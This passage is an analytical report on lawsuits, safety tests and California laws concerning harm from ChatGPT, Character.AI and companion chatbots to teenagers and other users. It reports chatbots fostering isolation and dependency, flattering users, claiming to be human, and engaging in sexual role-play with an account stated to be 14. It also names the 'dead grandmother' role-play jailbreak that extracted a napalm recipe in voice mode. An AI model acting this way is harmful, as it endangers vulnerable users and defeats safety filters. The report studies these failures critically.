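OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside strict liability. California law gives this argument some support. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues for extending product liability to social media features, but accepts that the doctrine covers tangible products and not services. Judges Kuhl and Conway disagreed on strict liability, and neither ruling binds Schulman. The families have also pleaded ordinary negligence, so losing on strict liability would weaken their cases but not end them.

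In its November 2025 answer to the Raine complaint, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It said he had a history of depression and suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT and was taking a medication that could make such thoughts worse, according to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*. OpenAI accused the family of quoting his chats selectively and gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders cannot check either side's version.

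OpenAI also pointed to its safeguards, stating in a filing that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). Adam also told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people around him. This is a serious answer to the claim that ChatGPT simply encouraged him, but it could also hurt OpenAI, because each time ChatGPT recognised a crisis, it had a chance to do more. Jain's complaint is that it never shut the conversation down. Whether that would have helped is a clinical question, and Jain herself worried about the effect on dependent teenagers when Character.AI cut off their access.

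OpenAI's most controversial defence is misuse. TechSpot quotes the company's claim that Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use" of ChatGPT contributed to his death. OpenAI's terms prohibit users from seeking advice on suicide or self-harm and tell them not to treat ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth. In a press statement that PC Gamer carried, Jay Edelson, the Raines' lawyer, called the response "disturbing" and objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT the way it was programmed to work.

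Edelson has the stronger argument. Manufacturers generally remain responsible for misuse they could foresee, and a company that bans questions about suicide has foreseen that people will ask them. The terms are an even weaker defense against Adams's estate, because its claim is about her killing rather than her own use of ChatGPT.

### What proof of causation would require

The families have to show that a chatbot designed like GPT-4o can cause suicidal thinking or delusions in some people, and that it did so in their own case. Kuhl's lenient approach to the social media experts would help them on the first point. The petitioners said without qualification that chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users". They expect each side to challenge the other's experts, so that claim will have to hold up in court.

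Heavy chatbot use could be a cause of illness or a symptom of it, since a person who is becoming ill may withdraw from friends, sleep badly and talk to a chatbot all night. Even a long list of users who died is not enough to show that ChatGPT contributed to their deaths, because its audience is so large. The petitioners cite about 68 million weekly users in the United States. At the national suicide rate of roughly 14 deaths per 100,000 people a year, more than 9,000 people in a group that size would die by suicide annually even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, and some of them would have discussed their plans with it.

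In an individual case, the most useful evidence would be a full transcript compared with medical records to show when symptoms began and whether they changed as use increased. Experts could also send the same messages many times to a less sycophantic version of the model, since its replies vary, and compare the results. This would test whether the design was responsible for the replies, which a transcript alone cannot show.

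A company can be liable for making an existing condition worse, so Adam's history of depression does not settle whether ChatGPT was a substantial factor in his death. Suicide is a separate problem, because American courts have traditionally treated it as the dead person's own act, for which others are not liable. They make exceptions, including in some cases where the defendant caused the mental illness that led to the death. This may be another reason the petition attributes every death to a delusional disorder.

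Jain estimates that about 250 people have contacted her organisation since May 2024 about harm they blame on chatbots. That is a good reason to investigate, but it cannot give a rate of harm, because these people chose to get in touch, many presumably after seeing news of her cases, and nobody knows how many others were harmed but did not make contact. The complaints also range from lost sleep to suicide and involve several products with very different numbers of users. The estimate does not establish that chatbots were responsible, since it includes harms that people "attribute" to them.

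The same caution applies to her estimate that men make up roughly 80% of those who contacted her. The estimate does not support the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's conclusion that chatbot addiction is "especially prevalent among boys and men", because men may use chatbots more or be likelier to contact a lawyer about them.

### Medical advice and the October suits

In May 2026 the lawyers expanded their claims from emotional dependency to medical advice. Tech Justice Law, SMVLC and a Yale Law School project sued OpenAI on behalf of the parents of a man who died of a drug overdose, allegedly because of ChatGPT's advice. Other plaintiffs have brought similar claims. A Florida pastor alleges that bad advice from ChatGPT, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health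 Advice*. In October the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy alleged that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that they accuse it of effectively practising medicine without a licence.

Causation is easier to prove in these cases. If a patient followed a specific instruction and suffered the physical harm a doctor would have predicted, the families do not have to prove what caused a mental illness. The product liability claim is harder because the alleged defect is wrong information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a publisher liable to readers who became seriously ill after relying on its mushroom guide. The families can reply that ChatGPT, unlike a book, can ask about symptoms and tailor its advice.

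Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits on 14 October 2026. SMVLC joined the suit about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April. His father alleges that ChatGPT began acting as a philosophy mentor after Mathias mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, and that it steered him towards the idea that life is suffering. He also alleges that ChatGPT did not end the conversation or alert emergency services when Mathias became suicidal. In two of the other suits, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege that months of manipulation caused their psychosis, from which they are recovering. McKool Smith, a commercial trial firm, is co-counsel for both.

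The Habib case could avoid the defence that OpenAI used against the Raines. Tech Justice Law (2026) says that Mathias had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. This helps the family's case but is not conclusive, because teenagers often hide distress and the lack of another known cause does not prove that ChatGPT was responsible. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father also says that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Both words are common in discussions of ancient ethics, so the count matters much less than what ChatGPT wrote around them.

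### Remedies and the state suits

Compensation alone would not make OpenAI change ChatGPT, but the families have also pleaded unfair business practices, a claim that lets a California court order a company to change its conduct. In May 2026 Tech Justice Law published *Designing Technology Remedies*, a framework meant to help courts in social media and chatbot cases decide what to order. It fills a gap, because a judge who finds a chatbot too sycophantic still has to specify how it should behave and how to check that it does. The Character.AI settlement offers courts no model because it is confidential.

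State governments are now making similar arguments. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight more states followed on 14 October, accusing the company of misleading the public about safety and collecting children's data without proper consent. Phillips (2026), in *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*, describes the eight states' cases as consumer protection suits. This gives the states an advantage over the families, because they can generally win by proving deception, without proving that ChatGPT caused anyone's death.

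## What did Common Sense Media and the Center for Humane Technology contribute, and how strong is their evidence?

A transcript shows what a chatbot wrote to one person. Common Sense Media tested several apps to see whether other teenagers could get similar replies, and the Center for Humane Technology studied Character.AI's design for the lawyers suing over it. Both nonprofits also wanted new laws.

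### The April 2025 assessment

On 30 April 2025, Common Sense Media released assessments of Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and some similar products. In *AI Companions Decoded* (2025), it announced that the whole category posed "unacceptable risks" to anyone under 18. The hearing on whether to dismiss Garcia's suit took place the same week (Greenfield, *The dangers of AI companions*, 2025).

Common Sense Media's earlier advice was much milder. After Garcia sued, it told parents to keep companions away from children under 13, set strict time limits and check in regularly, according to Creative Collaboration's *AI companions aren’t safe for anyone under 18, states blockbuster report* (2025), a repost of a Mashable story. Stanford's Brainstorm Lab, which works on technology and mental health, helped with the early research, advised on the testing plan and commented on the final report. Its psychiatrists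 brought clinical knowledge that Common Sense needed, but their approval was not an independent review because they had helped design the tests.

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) of Character.AI describes the testing in detail. Testers set up accounts as 14-year-olds, 17-year-olds and adults, then chatted by text and by voice. They looked for sexual misconduct, violence, manipulation, verbal abuse, bias and encouragement of self-harm.

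The text filters often worked. Characters refused many sexual requests from teen accounts and generally offered a suicide hotline when a tester plainly mentioned self-harm. But some testers found the filters seemed to disappear in voice mode. One character engaged in sexual role-play with a tester who had said they were 14, and another explained how to make napalm after refusing to do so in text.

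Other failures were less dramatic. One character supported a decision to drop out of school by a tester posing as a 14-year-old. Another was enthusiastic about a camping trip away from other people, although the tester had mentioned hearing voices and not eating. Characters often said they were not human, but on every test account, some claimed to be real or to have feelings.

In *Kids and teens under 18 shouldn't use AI companion apps*, Duffy describes similar exchanges on the other two apps. When a tester told a Replika companion that friends thought the two of them talked too much, it replied that the tester shouldn't let others "dictate how much we talk". A Nomi companion called being with a real boyfriend "a betrayal".

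Under the method described in *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, Common Sense Media rates each product on eight principles, weighing how likely a harm is against how serious it would be, and then gives an overall rating. It rated Character.AI "unacceptable" for child safety, human connection and effectiveness, "high risk" on four other principles and "moderate risk" on one. The effectiveness rating is odd, since the group's complaint was that the app is "all too effective at hooking users". Common Sense gave no figures for likelihood, so readers cannot tell whether a rating reflects common harms or rare but severe ones.

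The group recommended a minimum age of 18, age checks that do more than ask for a birth date, closer scrutiny of emotional manipulation, and research into long-term effects.

### What the tests can show

The testers proved that Character.AI could produce harmful replies. They did not show how often an ordinary teenager would see one, because Common Sense did not report how many conversations they held or what share contained harmful replies. They also could not show that the replies injure anyone, since the users were adults playing a part. Common Sense calls its results for this type of product "imperfect and directional".

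The prompts also matter. To get the napalm recipe, the tester used a well-known trick, asking the character to play a dead grandmother who used to recite it at bedtime. A teenager would try that only if they were already looking for the recipe. The dropout and camping exchanges are more worrying because the testers talked the way a troubled teenager might, and the characters went along with them.

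Another advocacy group, ParentsTogether Action (2025), did count harmful interactions. Working with the Heat Initiative, its adult researchers spent 50 hours on Character.AI using child accounts and recorded 669, or about one every five minutes. This rate is more informative than a selection of bad examples, but it comes from adults who were looking for harmful interactions. Common Sense Media later reported that more than a quarter of the outputs from AI toys were inappropriate.

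The voice-mode failure is the most useful finding for a product liability lawyer, because the text filters suggest the company already had a safer design available. However, these tests took place after Sewell Setzer's death, so they cannot establish how the version he used behaved.

Common Sense also based its rating partly on the lawsuits. It cited "documented real-world harms" as a reason, and its list of those harms repeated the allegations of Garcia and the Texas families as fact, although no court had tested them. The rating therefore doesn't independently confirm what the families alleged, though the test transcripts are separate evidence that the app could behave badly.

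### Evidence of benefit and the companies' replies

Common Sense acknowledged that companion chatbots might ease loneliness, encourage creativity, give sensible advice about friendship and let teenagers discuss things they could not raise elsewhere. It argued that these benefits were unreliable because a character that helps with a story will also go along with something dangerous.

Common Sense Media examined two studies that companion companies often cite. One found that companions reduced loneliness, but the study lasted only a week, and Common Sense pointed out that people who did not use a companion followed a similar pattern. In the other, Stanford researchers surveyed about 1,000 students who used Replika, and 3% said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. The Markup's *Kids should avoid AI companion bots* reports that the assessment called this study limited because its subjects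 had used Replika for only a month, but a month was the minimum length of use.

Common Sense's better objection was that the researchers collected their data in late 2021, when Replika was not programmed to start intimate relationships. The study also had no comparison group, and students who disliked the app had probably stopped using it before the survey. Still, 3% of 1,000 is about 30 people, and anyone proposing a ban would need to take such users seriously if their accounts are right.

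Common Sense Media was less strict with evidence that supported its own position. It cited a four-week study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. Common Sense also said four weeks was too short to establish whether companions relieve loneliness, and the same limit applies to evidence that they cause it.

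None of the companies gave Common Sense the information it requested, and none saw the findings before publication. Character.AI told Duffy that the group had asked for "a large amount of proprietary information". The company conceded that its controls were imperfect, but said teenagers used the app "in incredibly positive ways" and that it hoped Common Sense had spoken to some of them. This last point is a fair criticism, because the tests used adults posing as teenagers.

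Nomi's chief executive agreed that children should not use his app, and Replika's chief executive said Replika was only for adults. Their dispute with Common Sense was therefore about whether their age checks worked, and its testers got past them easily. Only Character.AI defended letting teenagers use companion chatbots.

### What teenagers reported

Common Sense did ask teenagers directly in a separate survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) reported that 72% had used an AI companion at least once, 52% used one at least a few times a month and 13% used one daily.

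The survey described companions as "digital friends or characters" for personal conversations. It excluded homework helpers but allowed teenagers to count ChatGPT or Claude if they used it as a companion. Robb, the group's head of research, told Klein that he wondered whether some had counted ordinary chatbots anyway (*One-Third of Teens Are as ‘Satisfied’ Talking to a Chatbot*, 2025). The sample also calls for caution because 341 of the teenagers came from a panel that was not randomly recruited, according to EMARKETER's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025).

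The 72% figure is a poor measure of how many teenagers have anything like an AI friend. Only 33% used companions for social interaction or relationships, including 12% who used them for emotional or mental health support, 9% as a friend and 8% for romance or flirting.

The other findings were mixed:

- 80% of users spent more time with their friends than with companions
- 39% of users had applied social skills they practised with a companion in real life
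- 34% of users had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did
- 33% of users had discussed something important with a companion instead of a person

Robb and Mann found that 10% of teenagers considered conversations with companions more satisfying than those with friends, and another 21% considered them about the same. They calculated these percentages from all the teenagers surveyed, including the 28% who had never used a companion. If only users gave either answer, about 43% of users did so.

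Other people overstated some of these numbers when they repeated them. Klein wrote that about a third of users found companions more satisfying than friends, but that third includes users who saw no difference. The American Institute for Boys and Men (2025) said one in five teenagers spent at least as much time with companions as with friends, when the figure was one in five teenage users, which is about 14% of all teenagers.

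Common Sense has exaggerated too. Common Sense Media (2025) announced in November that three in four teenagers use AI for companionship, "which includes emotional and mental health support", but its own survey had found that 12% used companions for such support. Common Sense Media's *Social AI Companions* also treats the 33% who took serious matters to a companion as proof that the bad advice in its tests is "happening in practice", although the survey did not ask what advice they received.

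A newer Common Sense Media survey, *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), comes closer to measuring what real children encounter. It covered 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of those who had used chatbots, 17% said one had told or shown them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age. Only a third of that group had told a trusted adult, so parents' reports probably miss most such incidents.

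The same survey found that 54% of daily AI users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used AI rarely or never. Common Sense acknowledged that lonely children may turn to AI, or that relying on AI may displace healthier ways of coping. The survey covers every kind of AI, including search summaries, so it is limited evidence about companions in particular.

### Later tests of general chatbots

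In August 2025 Common Sense Media (2025) recommended that no one under 18 use Meta AI, which was open to 13-year-olds through Instagram and other Meta products. Testers found that it discussed self-harm and other dangerous activities, ignored requests for support and pretended to be a real person.

The group took longer to reach a similar view of ChatGPT. In April 2025 it rated general chatbots a "moderate" risk for teenagers and suggested that a standard assistant might be safer to talk to than a companion. The Raines sued OpenAI four months later, and by November the group was advising against general chatbots for mental health support as well.

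That November assessment covered ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. Common Sense Media (2025) reported that the chatbots' responses to explicit talk of suicide had "improved significantly", but that the chatbots still missed warning signs of conditions such as eating disorders, mania and psychosis. The companies have since released new models, so these results are a year out of date.

### Should companies bar minors from companions?

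The best argument for a ban is that the possible harm is severe and the companies have not shown they can prevent it. Teenagers are more impulsive than adults and still learning how relationships work, and a companion chatbot that agrees with everything and is always available gives them little practice at disagreement. They can also get many of the benefits from friends, counsellors or less intimate software.

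However, it is difficult to define a companion for the purposes of a ban. A narrow definition leaves out ChatGPT, which Adam Raine used, while a broad one could take away software that most children use for schoolwork. Torney (2025), who led Common Sense's AI assessments, told the US Senate that children reach companions through Instagram as well as dedicated apps, so a ban on those apps alone would miss many of the children the group is concerned about.

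Enforcement would also require adults to prove their age. In a letter quoted by The Markup, the Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that age verification "threatens the free speech and privacy of all users". Jain's worry about cutting off dependent teenagers applies to a ban too. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) counts a product's vulnerability to being shut down among the traits that can harm users.

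Even Nina Vasan, the Brainstorm Lab psychiatrist who advised Common Sense, does not think a ban must be permanent. In another Mashable story on Creative Collaboration, she said that companies should build companions on models suited to children's development.

Common Sense's tests, in which an app engaged in sexual role-play with a supposed 14-year-old, are enough for a parent to refuse the app, even without proof of causation. A legislature that wants to keep every minor away from a form of conversation needs more evidence, partly because courts will examine the law under the First Amendment. The most useful evidence would come from a long-term study comparing similar teenagers with and without access to these apps, but nobody has published one yet.

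Regulators can get information that advocates cannot. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, can require services to explain how they protect users. It lists changes at several companion chatbot companies, including new detection of self-harm material at Nomi. Common Sense could only ask the companies for information, and they refused to provide it.

### From advice to law

In 2025 Common Sense backed two California bills. According to The Markup, one required chatbot makers to have a protocol for conversations about self-harm and to report annually to the state's suicide prevention office. Megan Garcia spoke for it at the state Capitol. Business groups opposed its definition of a companion chatbot and its provision letting individuals sue, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation said the bill would not survive a First Amendment challenge. The other bill, AB 1064, would have prohibited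 emotionally manipulative chatbots for children.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the first bill, SB 243, in October 2025, but by then Common Sense had withdrawn its support because it thought late amendments had weakened the bill. He vetoed AB 1064, the bill closest to Common Sense's own recommendation, saying its restrictions were so broad that they might amount to a total ban on minors' use.

Common Sense then proposed a ballot measure. OpenAI filed a rival one, and in January 2026 the two agreed on a joint measure. Other child-safety advocates objected that it would protect AI companies from accountability. Common Sense had reason to compromise, since a ballot fight against OpenAI would have been expensive, but it was awkward to negotiate with a company whose products it rates. Common Sense and OpenAI had also been partners on AI education since 2024.

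The next law came from the legislature instead. On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The law does not ban minors from using companion chatbots.

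Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, adds that companies must verify ages, provide parental controls and take reasonable measures against harmful output, including romantic role-play, excessive flattery and manipulation that isolates users from friends and family. This list closely resembles the design defects alleged in the families' complaints. Future plaintiffs could cite a breach of the law as evidence of negligence, but the law came too late for the families whose children had already died.

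OpenAI helped negotiate the law and supported it while defending itself against Adam's parents. Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic also took part, and Forlini reports that Anthropic avoided the requirements because it does not allow users under 18. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes a wider effort by technology companies to shape state rules so that some of their main products are exempt.

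### CHT's work for the plaintiffs

The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) worked for the plaintiff's side in the Garcia case. Its *Litigation Case Study* says CHT taught the legal team how Character.AI worked and researched the app's design and the psychological risks of similar chatbots. This help was valuable to injury lawyers who had to explain to a judge why a typing indicator or a character's claim to be human was a design choice.

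SMVLC had previously represented CHT in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, in which a technology trade group challenged a California law on children's online safety. CHT played a smaller, technical role in the launch of the Raine case.

A consultant helps a client make its case and, unlike an independent evaluator, isn't expected to publish results that hurt it. American court rules also generally let a party withhold a consultant's work from the other side if the consultant won't testify. CHT says its research "demonstrated" that Sewell's experience was not a one-off, but doesn't say how many tests or users this claim is based on. Because the case settled, the defence never cross-examined anyone about that research at trial. Common Sense's tests support the narrower claim that other accounts could get similar replies.

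Much of CHT's work was public persuasion. It helped frame the case as a result of the race to build more capable AI, which it said had pushed Character.AI to release a product with few safeguards. It also presented the case to the European Commission and at a conference for state attorneys general. According to CHT, the case had appeared in the media more than 150 times by June 2025. That count doesn't show how much CHT contributed, because a bereaved mother was already telling the story well.

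CHT overstates what happened in court. It says Judge Conway "pierced the corporate veil" by keeping the founders in the case. Piercing the veil means holding owners liable for their company's wrongs, but Conway only let the claims against the founders continue for the time being. CHT says the ruling showed that AI can be a product, without mentioning that Conway limited this to defects in the app itself. It also gives the wrong month for the filing of the suit.

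CHT's claims about political influence are more plausible. It says the Texas suit led that state's attorney general to investigate Character.AI. He did announce an investigation three days after the families sued, but it also covered 14 other companies. CHT also attributes a wave of state chatbot bills in 2025 partly to the lawsuits. Garcia's testimony in California and the name of Adam's Law support that.

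The lawsuits probably also influenced Character.AI's decision to restrict users under 18, but indirectly. The company told Fortune (2025) that it was responding at least partly to questions from regulators, some of whom had become interested after the families sued. Garcia, her lawyers, journalists and Common Sense were all pressing the company at the time, so there is no good way to work out CHT's share of the credit.
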